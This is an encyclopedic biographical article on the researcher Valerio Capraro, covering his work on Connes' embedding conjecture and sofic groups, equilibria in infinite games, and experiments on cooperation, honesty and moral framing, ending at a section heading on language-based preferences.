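# Valerio Capraro: from pure mathematics to behavioural science and generative AI

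## Mathematical training, academic posts and the first papers on games

Valerio Capraro is an Italian researcher who studies cooperation, honesty and other moral behaviour. In recent years he has also studied large language models (AI systems that learn from text to predict what comes next) and their effects on the people who use them. He holds a PhD in mathematics, according to his author profile on Fifteen Eighty Four, the Cambridge University Press blog. The University of Milano-Bicocca's staff page lists him as associate professor of general psychology. He was an algebraist when he took up game theory, which led him to experiments on people and then to AI. In his profile for The Conversation, he writes that he "studied mathematics but later turned into a social scientist".

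The addresses on his papers give a rough chronology. The two papers about games described below, dated April 2011 and March 2012, place him at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland, with support from a Swiss National Science Foundation project. He then worked in the Department of Mathematics at the University of Southampton, the address he gave in the preface to *Introduction to Sofic and Hyperlinear groups and Connes' Embedding Conjecture* (2013), a monograph he wrote with the logician Martino Lupini. The book's title page places him at the Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (CWI), the Dutch research centre for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam. He probably moved there between 2013, when he and Lupini gave the course in Brazil that the book grew out of, and 2015, when it appeared in print.

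*Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) records that he spent the spring of 2015 at the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute in Berkeley, the home institution of his co-author Hélène Barcelo, and lists his address that July as still CWI. By January 2020 he was in the Department of Economics at Middlesex University London, according to EconPapers' *Details about Valerio Capraro*. He was a Senior Lecturer in Economics there, and Middlesex University's *Dr Valerio Capraro* now lists him among past staff. He later moved to Milan-Bicocca.

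### Connes' embedding conjecture

Most of Capraro's papers before 2014 are in pure mathematics. The MaRDI portal's database entry for his mathematical publications, *Valerio Capraro*, begins with a 2009 paper on Hilbert lattices and includes work on Banach spaces, ultrafilters and the geometry of discrete spaces. A recurring problem in the list is how far infinite-dimensional algebras resemble finite matrices.

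An n×n matrix acts on a space of n dimensions. A von Neumann algebra is a collection of operators, possibly on an infinite-dimensional space, that contains the sums, products, adjoints and (in a suitable sense) limits of its members. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and dividing it by n gives the identity matrix trace 1. The trace of a projection is then the fraction of the space's dimensions that it projects onto, so for n×n matrices it can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. A *II₁ factor* is an infinite-dimensional von Neumann algebra that has a trace of this kind and in which only multiples of the identity commute with every element. Its projections can have any trace from 0 to 1.

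The French mathematician Alain Connes suggested in 1976, almost in passing, that every such algebra is a limit of matrix algebras. Capraro and Lupini quote the remark: "Apparently such an imbedding ought to exist for all II₁ factors". Their precise version goes as follows. Take a separable II₁ factor M with trace τ (separable means, roughly, that countably many elements suffice to approximate all the others), any finite set F of elements of M, and any tolerance ε > 0. Then there should be a size n and a function Φ from M to the n×n complex matrices, with Φ(1) = 1, such that for all x and y in F:

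- ‖Φ(x + y) − (Φ(x) + Φ(y))‖₂ < ε. Adding two elements and then passing to matrices gives nearly the same result as passing to matrices and then adding.
- ‖Φ(xy) − Φ(x)Φ(y)‖₂ < ε. The same holds for multiplication.
- |τ(x) − tr Φ(x)| < ε, where tr is the normalised trace of a matrix. Each element keeps nearly the trace it had.

The size n may grow as F gets larger or ε smaller, so a single matrix algebra need not work for every F and ε. The norm ‖x‖₂ = τ(x\*x)^½, where x\* is the adjoint of x, measures an average. A matrix with a single 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has norm 1/√n, which is close to zero when n is large. Φ can therefore be very inaccurate in a few dimensions as long as it is accurate in nearly all of them.

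Few people took up the remark for fifteen years. In the early 1990s, Dan Voiculescu used the conjecture in defining a notion of entropy for these algebras, and Eberhard Kirchberg proved it equivalent to the statement that two standard ways of forming the tensor product of a particular algebra with itself give the same result. Other equivalent forms followed, and Capraro's *A Survey on Connes' Embedding Conjecture* (2010) collected the algebraic and topological approaches. Capraro also worked on the problem himself, with Florin Rădulescu. Their paper *Cyclic Hilbert spaces and Connes' embedding problem* (2011) did not settle the conjecture, but it showed that there would be an algorithm for checking it if a certain question about embedding Hilbert spaces with extra structure had a positive answer.

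### Sofic and hyperlinear groups

The monograph with Lupini applies the same idea to groups. A group is a set with an associative operation, an identity and inverses, such as the integers under addition or the permutations of n objects under composition. The normalised Hamming distance between two permutations of n points is the share of points that they send to different places. A countable group is *sofic* if permutations can approximate any finite piece of it. For any finite set F of elements and any tolerance ε > 0, there must be some n and a way to assign a permutation of n points to each group element that meets two conditions. For all g and h in F, the permutation for gh must be within ε of the product of those for g and h, and the permutation for each g in F other than the identity must move at least a fixed positive share r(g) of the points.

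The integers are an easy case, because the integer k can act on n points spaced evenly around a circle by rotating them k places. Rotating by j places and then by k places is exactly the same as rotating by j + k places, and any rotation by at least one but fewer than n places moves every point.

Although r(g) can be tiny, there is a standard way to increase the share of points moved, which Lupini gives as an exercise in his chapter on groups. If a permutation fixes a share s of the points, then its action on k-tuples of points fixes only a share sᵏ of the tuples. A permutation that moves 10 per cent of points therefore moves more than 90 per cent of the 22-tuples, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1. Using tuples also increases the errors in the products, so one has to begin with a smaller ε.

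*Hyperlinear* groups satisfy the analogous condition with unitary matrices in place of permutations and the averaging norm above (for matrices, the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt norm) in place of the Hamming distance. Gábor Elek and Endre Szabó proved that every sofic group is hyperlinear. Pestov (2008) gives a short proof in *Hyperlinear and Sofic Groups*. If each permutation is written as a matrix of zeros and ones, the Hamming distance is exactly half the square of the matrix distance, so when one goes to zero the other does too. Hyperlinear groups are linked to Connes because every countable group generates a von Neumann algebra, and the group is hyperlinear when that algebra satisfies the approximation conditions.

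Mathematicians care about sofic and hyperlinear groups because facts about finite objects tend to remain true for them. For example, if a and b are square matrices and ab = 1, then ba = 1. Irving Kaplansky conjectured the same for finite combinations of elements of any group with coefficients in any field, and Elek and Szabó proved it for sofic groups. Whether their proof covered every group depended on whether any countable group fails to be sofic. Capraro and Lupini call this question, and the same question about hyperlinear groups, "strikingly" open.

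### The refutation, and the groups found in 2026

In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen refuted Connes' conjecture as a corollary of MIP\* = RE, a theorem in quantum complexity theory. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (Goldbring, 2021) gives two ways to derive the refutation from the theorem, one through Kirchberg's reformulation and one through logic.

Both concern *nonlocal games*. *Model theory and Ultrapower Embedding Problems in Operator Algebras* (Goldbring, 2022) defines such a game by a probability distribution over pairs of questions and a rule for judging answers. A referee draws a pair, sends one question to Alice and the other to Bob, and applies the rule to their answers. Alice and Bob cannot talk to each other, but they may share entangled quantum particles. A computer can search through finite-dimensional strategies to find better and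 better lower bounds on their best chance of winning. If Connes had been right, a second search would have supplied upper bounds that converge to the same number, and the two searches together could have computed it to any accuracy. MIP\* = RE implies that no program can do this for every game, because one can translate the question of whether a given computer program ever halts into a game of this kind.

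The refutation affected less of the monograph than the book's title might suggest. Its chapter on groups does not assume the conjecture. The chapter that Capraro wrote alone consists largely of equivalences, which still hold when both statements are false. One such statement, that Kirchberg's two tensor products coincide, is now known to be false. Nathanial Brown's invariants, which that chapter also covers, still apply to the II₁ factors that satisfy the approximation conditions. The refutation also did not settle the open problem about groups, since an algebra that violates the conditions need not come from a group. The existence of a non-sofic group was still an open question in April 2026, according to *On minimal non-sofic and ω-non-sofic groups* (2026).

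It was open until 1 August 2026, when OpenAI announced a construction of a non-sofic group in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of its Astra model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company published machine-checkable proofs of all ten. The group lies inside the invertible elements of an object called the binary Leavitt algebra, as MathWorld explains. The argument builds on earlier work by Gábor Kun and by Kun with Andreas Thom, as the Rényi Institute (2026), Kun's employer in Budapest, pointed out. More examples followed within weeks. In *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group*, Sandhu and Thom (2026) found one among the hyperbolic groups, a class with strong geometric constraints. They reworked an AI-generated argument, and their group has a presentation with somewhat fewer than 4 × 10¹³² generators.

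The hyperlinear half of the problem was settled in the autumn. Thom (2026), in *A conditional construction of a nonhyperlinear group and the centralizer problem*, derived a nonhyperlinear group from an unproved assumption, and Alekseev, Liu and Thom (2026), in *Spectral gap, internality of relative commutants, and non-hyperlinear groups*, supplied the missing ingredients. Wang and Zhi (2026), in *An Explicit Polynomial Counterexample to Connes' Embedding Conjecture*, then expressed the obstruction as a polynomial in six non-commuting variables, with degree 72 and 33 terms. One coefficient is a power of 2 whose exponent has more than 16,000 digits. The polynomial's normalised trace is at least 3/4 for self-adjoint matrices of any size with norm at most 1, but it is −1 for one choice of elements in the von Neumann algebra of a certain group. Matrices therefore cannot approximate those elements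 closely, so the group is not hyperlinear, and by Elek and Szabó's theorem it is not sofic either. These examples do not disprove Kaplansky's conjecture, because being sofic is sufficient for it but nobody has shown it to be necessary.

### From amenable groups to games

Capraro's first papers on games date from the same years as his work on Connes' conjecture and use related mathematics. In a *one-shot game*, people choose only once, and each person's payoff depends on everyone's choices. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium, provided the players may randomise.

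The guarantee does not hold when players have infinitely many options. In Abraham Wald's 1945 example, two players each name an integer and the larger one wins. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to the integers, nearly all of the probability lies below some bound, so an opponent who names a number above that bound wins almost every time. Since both players can reason this way, no pair of strategies is stable.

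The tool is *amenability*, which John von Neumann introduced in 1929. A group is amenable if one can assign probabilities to its subsets so that shifting a subset by a group element never changes its probability. This is a way of choosing an element "uniformly". No ordinary probability does this on the integers, because all integers would need the same probability and infinitely many equal numbers cannot sum to 1. It becomes possible if probabilities only have to add up for finitely many disjoint sets at a time. Each integer then gets probability zero, and the even numbers get one half. Mathematicians call such an assignment an invariant mean. All amenable groups are sofic, which is one reason someone working on Connes' conjecture would already have known about invariant means.

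*Optimal strategies for a game on amenable semigroups* (Capraro and Morrison, 2011) begins with the multiplication game, in which two players each pick a positive number and the first player wins if the product starts with the digit 1, 2 or 3. Kent Morrison had already solved games of this type on compact groups, where an ordinary uniform distribution exists, but had left open the integers under addition and the positive integers under multiplication. The 2011 paper covers both cases, along with every other amenable semigroup (a semigroup is a set with an associative operation, whose elements may lack inverses). If the first player chooses x by an invariant mean ℓ, the product xy has the same distribution whatever y the second player chooses, so the expected payoff is ℓ(f), where f is the payoff function. The second player can fix the payoff at the same value in the same way, so neither can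 do better and ℓ(f) is the value of the game.

With these weaker probabilities, the expected payoff can depend on which player's choice one averages over first. In Wald's game, that order alone determines who has the advantage, although the rules treat the players alike. Capraro and Morrison respond by admitting only strategies for which the order makes no difference. They build these strategies around one invariant mean, fixed in advance, which they call a "loading". But on the integers, different invariant means give the set of positive numbers different probabilities. If the first player wins whenever the sum is positive, the value of the game therefore depends on the loading, and the rules give no basis for choosing one. Capraro and Morrison have a stronger reply to a related worry, because any strategy that was optimal in the ordinary sense stays optimal in the extended game.

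Capraro and Scarsini (2012), in *Existence of equilibria in countable games*, asked more broadly when a game has a Nash equilibrium if it has countably many options and any number of players, whose interests need not be opposed. They start from matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. If the two faces are treated as a group with two elements, the payoff depends only on the product of the choices. When everyone's payoff has this form on a finite group, choosing uniformly at random is an equilibrium, because one player's uniform choice makes the product uniform whatever the others do. The main theorem extends this to countable abelian groups, those in which the order of the operation does not matter, with invariant means replacing the uniform choice. Each player picks an invariant mean that maximises the average of their own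 payoff function.

To handle the order of averaging, Capraro and Scarsini take a weighted mix of all possible orders and prove that the equilibrium is the same for every choice of weights. Wald's game then has an equilibrium in which both players put all their probability on the positive integers but none on any particular one, so each player's number exceeds any given integer with probability 1. The weights affect only the winnings. With equal weights the players break even, and with all the weight on one order, one of them wins for certain. No one could actually play these strategies, because the proof that invariant means exist on the integers relies on the axiom of choice and there is no formula for one. The results extend the concept of equilibrium and make no claim about how people behave.

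### The games used in the experiments

In the semigroup paper, Capraro and his co-author thank the mathematician Marco Dall'Aglio for bringing them together. By the time it appeared in a journal in November 2013, Capraro was also publishing on much smaller games that people can actually play. That year he proposed a model of human cooperation.

In the *Prisoner's Dilemma* each of two players earns more by defecting, yet both earn more if both cooperate. Capraro and Barcelo describe cooperation between two people as paying a cost c to give the other a greater benefit b. With c = 1 and b = 3, the payoffs are these (the first number in each cell goes to Anna, the second to Bruno):

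| | Bruno cooperates | Bruno defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Anna defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Bruno cooperates, Anna gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. She does better by defecting in either case, and so does he. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both get 0 and would each get 2 if they both cooperated.

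In the *dictator game*, one person decides how to split a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. A dictator who cares only about their own money keeps everything, and when the game is anonymous and played once, giving cannot earn a favour or protect a reputation. Someone who still gives, or who cooperates with a stranger in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, must care about something other than their own payoff or reason in a way that Nash equilibrium leaves out.

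## Models and experiments on human cooperation and moral choice

Many people cooperate in one-shot, anonymous games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments that Capraro used to check his first model of this behaviour, between 37 and 65 per cent of participants cooperated, although Nash equilibrium predicts that nobody will. The rate varies with the payoffs, which makes it hard to sort people into fixed selfish and cooperative types. In *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Capraro (2013) inferred that one could calculate the average rate, at least roughly, from the payoffs alone.

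### The 2013 model

The model assumes that players forecast how the game would go if everyone played for themselves and how it would go if they played as a group, and then act on the more optimistic forecast. Capraro's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player $0.15 and mutual defection pays each $0.05. If only one player defects, the defector gets $0.20 and the other player gets nothing. This is Anna and Bruno's game at five cents a point, with five cents added to every payoff. The calculation has four steps.

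1. If both play for themselves, both defect, so the selfish forecast is $0.05.
2. If they play as a group, each hopes for $0.15, but the other may break away. The incentive to do so is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. The risk is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, which is what a defector loses if the partner defects too. The model sets the probability of breaking away at incentive / (incentive + risk) = 0.05/0.15 = 1/3.
3. A player who cooperates while the other breaks away gets nothing. The group forecast is therefore ⅔ × 0.15 + ⅓ × 0 = $0.10.
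4. Since $0.10 beats $0.05, the players rule out every pair of strategies that gives either of them less than $0.10 on average. The prediction is the Nash equilibrium of the game that remains. If both cooperate with probability λ, each expects 0.05 + 0.10λ. Each is still tempted to defect as often as the restriction permits, so λ falls to the lowest permitted value, 1/2.

The model thus predicts 50 per cent cooperation. In the experiment with these payoffs, cooperation was higher, at 58 per cent in one treatment and 65 per cent in another. For a second game, with payoffs of 10, 7, 3 and 0 instead of 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 and 0, the model predicts 25 per cent. Cooperation again exceeded the prediction, at 37 per cent of participants in a laboratory and 47 per cent online, where the stakes were a tenth as large.

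The model does better on the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two travellers each claim between 180 and 300 for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower claim, but whoever made it also gets a bonus, and the other loses the same amount. Nash equilibrium predicts claims of 180 whatever the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 5, Capraro's model predicts claims of 296 or 297, and the observed average was 295. With a bonus of 180, the model predicts the Nash claim of 180, which about 80 per cent of participants chose.

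The model produces these numbers without fitting any parameter to the data, which most rival models cannot do. But the experiments were already in print when Capraro built it, and he acknowledges that step 2 could weigh incentive against risk in many other ways. A more basic difficulty is that the two treatments with results of 58 and 65 per cent had the same payoffs and differed only in how the experimenters presented the game, so no formula that takes only payoffs as input can produce both numbers.

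Capraro, Polukarov and colleagues (2018) later extended the idea to the ultimatum game in *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* and tested it on new data. In this game, a proposer offers a split of some money, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. Their version predicts that proposers will treat a quarter of the money as already belonging to the responder, and then add whatever they would give as dictators dividing the rest. About 80 per cent of their participants did so. The others offered half in the ultimatum game and gave nothing as dictators.

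In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Joseph Halpern (2014), a computer scientist at Cornell, suppose that someone who intends to cooperate believes that a switch to defection might show. Let α be the believed chance that the other player would notice the switch and defect in return, and β the believed chance that the other would otherwise cooperate. Cooperating costs c and brings an expected βb, where b is the benefit each player can give the other. Defecting costs nothing but brings only (1 − α)βb. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection when αβb ≥ c. With b = 3, c = 1 and α = 1/2, a player who thinks the other has an 80 per cent chance of cooperating should cooperate (1.2 against 1), and one who puts the chance at 60 per cent should defect (0.9 against 1). Capraro and Halpern concede that the belief is arguably inappropriate in anonymous computer games, where nobody can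 notice a switch, but argue that people carry it over from everyday life, where guilt and hesitation are often visible. The condition explains why cooperation rises with b and falls with c, but predicting how often people cooperate requires measuring α and β.

### Intuition and time pressure

David Rand, a psychologist then at Yale, and his colleagues proposed the *social heuristics hypothesis*. It holds that people internalise whatever usually works in daily life, where most dealings are repeated and cooperation tends to pay off, and apply it automatically in unfamiliar situations such as laboratory experiments. Deliberation lets them notice that a one-shot game is different. If this is right, people who must decide quickly should cooperate more than people who must wait, provided cooperation has paid off where they live.

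Capraro and Cococcioni (2015) tested the proviso in *Social setting, intuition, and experience in lab experiments interact to shape cooperative decision-making*. They recruited 949 people in India through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, assuming that corruption there had taught residents not to rely on strangers. Each participant had $0.20 and could transfer any part of it to a partner, who would receive double that amount. Half had to decide within 10 seconds and half had to wait at least 30. Among the 449 who understood the game, those under time pressure transferred 27.9 per cent and those who waited transferred 28.6 per cent, practically the same share. The hypothesis predicts this, since neither habit nor reflection would favour cooperation there.

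The absence of an effect is weak support, however. The prediction is about people who had never played such games, and only 120 of the 449 fit that description. Participants also answered the comprehension questions after making their decision, and 246 passed in the waiting group against 203 in the group under time pressure. If hurrying made people more likely to fail, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. Capraro and Cococcioni also found that experienced participants cooperated more than inexperienced ones, but only under time pressure (p = 0.045). That result came from people who had overrun the time limit.

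The result for honesty was clearer. Capraro (2017), in *Does the truth come naturally?*, told 1,013 American participants that they would be assigned to Group 1 or Group 2 and would have to report which. A true report earned them and another participant $0.10 each, while a false one earned them $0.20 and the other participant $0.09. They learned their group only on the decision screen, so they knew in advance that lying paid more but not which number to type. Of those told to answer within 5 seconds, 56.7 per cent told the truth, compared with 44.2 per cent of those who had to wait 30 seconds. Capraro checked whether the hurried participants were merely confused. If they had answered at random, about half would have told the truth, and 56.7 per cent is significantly more than that.

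In the earlier experiment, the number on the screen was always the true one, so people in a hurry might simply have typed what they saw. Lying also raised the total payout from 20 to 29 cents, which gave people a reason to lie besides self-interest. Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018) removed both problems in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*, a study with 1,389 participants. Lying now moved five cents from the other person to the liar, and half the participants saw the other person's group number instead of their own. Time pressure raised honesty from 56.8 to 65.5 per cent among those who saw their own number, and from 69.7 to 72.5 per cent among those who saw the other person's, but the second rise was not statistically significant. If people were typing whatever was on the screen, honesty should have fallen in the second group. It did not, but the lack of a significant rise weakened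 the evidence that honesty is intuitive.

Time pressure is an indirect way to study intuition. In the 2018 experiment, participants under time pressure took 10.5 seconds on average, which leaves room for some thought, and only 8.4 per cent answered within five seconds. Excluding the slow participants would mean the groups were no longer random, because quick people may differ from slow people in other ways. With everyone included, the experiment measures the effect of telling people to hurry. The comparison group also has to wait, so a difference between the groups may come from the waiting as much as from the pressure.

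In 2012 Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that time pressure increased contributions in a public goods game, in which a group's contributions to a common pot are multiplied and shared equally. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, did not reproduce the effect. In 2017 Bouwmeester and colleagues combined 21 preregistered replications. When they included all participants, contributions under time pressure and delay differed by less than half a percentage point. When they included only participants who had kept to the time limits, those under pressure gave about ten points more, as one would expect if people who naturally decide quickly are also more generous. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, agreed that low compliance had undermined the earlier tests, but found support for the hypothesis that intuition favours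 cooperation when they used a design meant to improve compliance.

The meta-analyses do not agree either. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* summarises the earliest ones as finding that intuition increases cooperation when defecting is certain to pay more, and has no effect when cooperating might pay. In 2020 Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments and found a much smaller effect, which disappeared once they left out six experiments that had told participants to rely on emotion. For honesty, the meta-analysis that Capraro later cited in a review conflicts with his own result. It found that intuition makes people less truthful when the victim is abstract and makes no difference when the victim is a particular person, as in his game. There is also evidence against the opposite claim, that people cheat more under pressure. *Does Honesty Require Time?*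 reports a direct replication of a well-known 2012 experiment, with 428 participants instead of the original 72, in which time pressure did not increase cheating.

Capraro's position also changed. *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, which he wrote with Cococcioni in 2016, reports that extreme time pressure makes people more selfish, possibly because recognising that a strange game resembles everyday life takes a little effort. His meta-analysis, *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), covers altruism, honesty and other behaviour as well as cooperation. It proposes that people have internalised heuristics for self-preservation, such as avoiding harm to oneself and disliking having less than others, instead of a general intuition to be kind. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys question the framework that all these studies share. In seven studies, they asked people for a first answer under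 time pressure and mental load, then let them reconsider. Most people, selfish or generous, kept their first answer. If that is typical, deliberation changes few decisions in either direction, and forcing people to hurry should have small and unstable effects.

Margoni, Nava and colleagues (2026), with Capraro as joint last author, have since studied the question in children. For *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood*, they randomly assigned 537 Italian-speaking children aged 3 to 10 to answer quickly or after a delay. The tasks included moral dilemmas and child-sized versions of the economic games. In one game, according to Politis' *Study Finds Kindness Is More Instinctive in Younger Children*, the experimenters doubled the candies that four children put into a bowl and shared them out equally. The preprint, *The Rise of Deliberative Prosociality*, reports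 that among the youngest children quick answers were kinder and more honest than delayed ones. The gap narrowed with age because the delayed answers became more generous. An earlier study of 382 people, *Age-dependent changes in intuitive and deliberative cooperation*, found that reflection favours cooperation in adolescents and that intuition does so only from the age of 20. Together, the two studies would imply that intuition makes small children more prosocial, teenagers less so and adults more so again. That is possible, but differences between the tasks could produce the same pattern.

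### From outcomes to moral preferences

In the children's data, sharing, cooperating and telling the truth were correlated and formed a single statistical factor. Capraro had seen similar correlations in adults, which raised the question of what motive these behaviours share. Economists usually answer with *outcome-based preferences*, meaning that people dislike inequality or like a larger total payoff, to differing degrees. Truth-telling fits this explanation poorly, because some people refuse to lie even when the lie would benefit everyone equally. Capraro included his own 2013 model in his list of theories that such refusals contradict.

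Capraro and Rand (2018), in *Do the Right Thing*, designed a game to separate the two kinds of motive. One person chooses between two ways of paying three people:

| | Chooser | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal option** | 13 cents | 13 cents | 13 cents | 39 cents |
| **Efficient option** | 15 cents | 23 cents | 13 cents | 51 cents |

In one version, everyone starts with 13 cents and the instructions call it "nice" to move to the efficient option. In the other, players start with the efficient amounts and the instructions call it "nice" to restore equality. Both versions offer the same final payments, so a person who cares only about outcomes should make the same choice in both. In the first study, with 498 participants, 5.6 per cent chose equality when efficiency was called nice, compared with 47.2 per cent when equality was called nice.

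It was already known that wording can shift choices, so the stronger evidence comes from a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same people played. When equality was described as the nice option, 49.1 per cent of those who chose it cooperated, against 22.7 per cent of those who chose efficiency. When efficiency was described as the nice option, 36.3 per cent of those who chose it cooperated, against 14.5 per cent of those who chose equality. If people cooperated because they liked equality, cooperators would have chosen the equal option under both descriptions. The comparison with efficiency as the nice option includes only about 14 people who chose equality and is not significant by itself (p = 0.09), but the reversal appeared again in four further experiments with the dictator game.

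Those experiments, and a survey in which participants rated the options, addressed rival explanations. In the survey, 77 per cent of raters in one version and 86 per cent in the other regarded whichever option was called nice as the morally right one. Telling participants what four out of five earlier players had chosen made little difference, so they were not just copying the majority. The pattern also held when the generous act in the dictator game was to refrain from taking money, so a preference for acting over not acting cannot alone explain it. Tappin and Capraro (2018), in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, nevertheless criticised the design for mixing efficiency with self-interest, since the efficient option pays the chooser two cents more. They also thought it had not fully separated morality from action. The labels still had an effect in their refined test.

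A harder objection is that participants may be doing what the experimenter seems to want. Capraro and Rand say openly that their manipulation is to use labels that tell participants what the experimenter considers appropriate. Someone who likes to comply would choose the "nice" option and also share money in the dictator game, so the correlation between the games cannot distinguish that person from someone who wants to do right.

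### The utility function of 2021

Capraro set out the general theory with Matjaž Perc, a physicist at the University of Maribor in Slovenia. Their joint work began in 2018 with a paper outlining a research programme. It uses methods from statistical physics, the study of how large-scale order emerges from many interacting parts. The models are used to study which behaviour spreads through a population of simple agents, often linked in a network, who tend to copy whoever earns more instead of reasoning about their choices. Capraro and Perc applied this approach to lying with Daniele Vilone in 2019 and 2020, and to trust with Aanjaneya Kumar in 2020. For Capraro, it offered a possible explanation of where moral habits come from, a question that experiments on individuals leave open.

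Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, propose that person i values an action a at

u_i(a) = v_i(π_i(a)) + μ_i P_i(a).

Here π_i(a) is the money that i receives from action a, and v_i(π_i(a)) is what that money is worth to i. P_i(a) is how right i personally thinks the action is, and μ_i is how much i cares about doing right. Suppose a dictator with $10 values money at face value and rates keeping everything as 0 and giving half as 1. Keeping everything is then worth 10. If μ is 6, giving half is worth 5 + 6 = 11, so the dictator gives half. If μ is 4, giving half is worth only 9, so the dictator keeps the money. Researchers can estimate the terms by asking people to rate each action and then testing how well the ratings and payoffs predict their choices.

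Earlier models had a similar form but used *injunctive norms*, meaning what people think others approve of. Capraro and Perc prefer *personal norms* because, in an experiment by Arthur Schram and Gary Charness, advice about what others approve of made dictators more generous only when their choices were public. Their formula also accounts for an old puzzle: responders in the ultimatum game reject an 8–2 split more often when the proposer could have offered 5–5 than when the only alternative was 10–0. The money is the same in both cases, but the offer looks worse when a fair split was available.

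The case for personal norms is weaker than the case against explanations based only on outcomes. In 2018 Capraro and Rand called the perceived morality in their game an injunctive norm, and wrote that "the moral ideal is not individual and can be very easily manipulated". Three years later, Capraro and Perc used the same experiments as evidence for a term that differs from person to person. They also cite a working paper in which appeals to the two norms had similar effects and, when the norms conflicted, some people followed one and some the other. Some kinds of cooperation also do not fit, since a preference for efficiency seems to explain the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating pays only if the other person cooperates too.

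The function also does not specify what people will consider right. Researchers have to ask them, and people may call an action right because they want to take it, as Capraro and Rand had warned about earlier work of this type. Since changing one word in the instructions can alter the ratings, Capraro and Perc suggest estimating P from the language itself. Capraro, Halpern and Perc took up that suggestion in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022).

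### Ten-cent decisions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from online workers making decisions about a few cents. Capraro chose small stakes deliberately. He cites studies in which behaviour changes when a little money is introduced, then stays stable until the sums approach a month's salary, and he notes that some researchers doubt it changes even then. But these studies concern bargaining, cooperation and punishment, not lying. Capraro mentions insurance fraud as a reason to study honesty, and such fraud is very different from a lie that gains ten cents and costs a stranger one cent.

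In the 2021 formula, larger sums increase the money term, while the moral term stays the same unless people also judge the act differently. Moral preferences should therefore matter most when little money is at stake, as in these games, which is a reason for caution about the results. The samples are also selective. In the 2018 honesty experiment, about a third of the 2,033 recruits failed the comprehension questions and dropped out, and regular Mechanical Turk workers have often seen similar tasks.

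When Capraro and Perc wrote their review, they knew of only one study of personal norms with consequences beyond the experiment, by Capraro and four colleagues in 2019. In that study, asking people to state what they thought was morally right just before they decided whether to give to a real humanitarian organisation raised donations by 44 per cent.

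## Language in economic decisions and the use of language models to measure it

Researchers need a new survey to estimate the moral term in the 2021 formula whenever someone rewords the instructions, unless they can measure the wording itself. Capraro first tried to measure wording in 2019 with an older tool, and later turned to large language models.

### Six verbs for one choice

In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) used a dictator game with only two options: either the dictator got $0.50 and the other person got nothing, or the reverse. In one condition people chose between "Steal from the other participant" and "Don't steal from the other participant". In the other conditions the verb was *take*, *demand*, *give*, *donate* or *boost*, and nothing else in the instructions changed. Any difference between the conditions was therefore a *framing effect*, a change in choices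 caused by describing the same payoffs differently.

The analysis covered 567 American Mechanical Turk workers, who had all correctly identified which option would earn them more. The table shows how many kept the money, along with two measures of the wording.

| Verb | Kept the money | Dictionary score | Moral gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| boost | 95.0% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| give | 91.5% | 0 | 0.33 |
| donate | 88.5% | 0.625 | 0.38 |
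| demand | 85.5% | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| take | 84.5% | 0 | 0.66 |
| steal | 70.5% | −0.5 | 0.99 |

*Steal* made people significantly less selfish than every other verb did, and *boost* made them significantly more selfish than *demand* and *take* did. The other differences could be due to chance.

The dictionary score comes from SentiWordNet, a database that rates each sense of a word for positivity and negativity. Capraro and Vanzo expected people to avoid actions with ugly names and be drawn to actions with attractive ones, so they predicted that both strongly negative and strongly positive verbs would produce generosity. They found a U-shaped curve (p = 0.008), but its positive arm is hardly visible, since only 11.5 per cent of people donated. The scores also mispredict the effects of individual verbs. *Boost* is rated positive and *take* neutral, yet *boost* produced less generosity.

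They then asked new participants to rate the actions. The moral gap in the table is the rating of the generous option minus the rating of the selfish one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The six verbs fall in the same order by moral gap as they do by the choices people made. In a utility function like the one in the previous section, a dictator who values money at face value gives up the $0.50 when μ times the gap exceeds 0.50. This requires a μ of 0.51 under *steal* and 2.28 under *boost*, so only people who care far more about doing right will give the money away under *boost*.

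The fit is good, but it is based on six averages. Capraro and Vanzo compared all fifteen pairs of verbs and found that a wider gap in moral ratings raised generosity at a similar rate. Those fifteen comparisons reuse the same six groups of people, so they provide much less evidence than fifteen separate experiments would. For the preprint, Capraro and Vanzo used 413 raters and also asked some of them how each choice would make them feel. The gap in feelings fitted the data about as well as the gap in moral ratings. The published article reports moral ratings from 221 participants.

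A rival explanation is that the verbs suggest who owns the money. *Give*, *donate* and *boost* suggest that it belongs to the dictator, while *steal*, *take* and *demand* suggest that it belongs to the other person. All three verbs in the first set produced less generosity than any verb in the second (8.5 per cent against 19.6 per cent overall). Capraro and Vanzo reply that ownership has no significant effect once they control for the SentiWordNet score and its square. But that control relies on scores they found unsatisfactory, so ownership could still explain the difference.

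### The argument for language-based preferences

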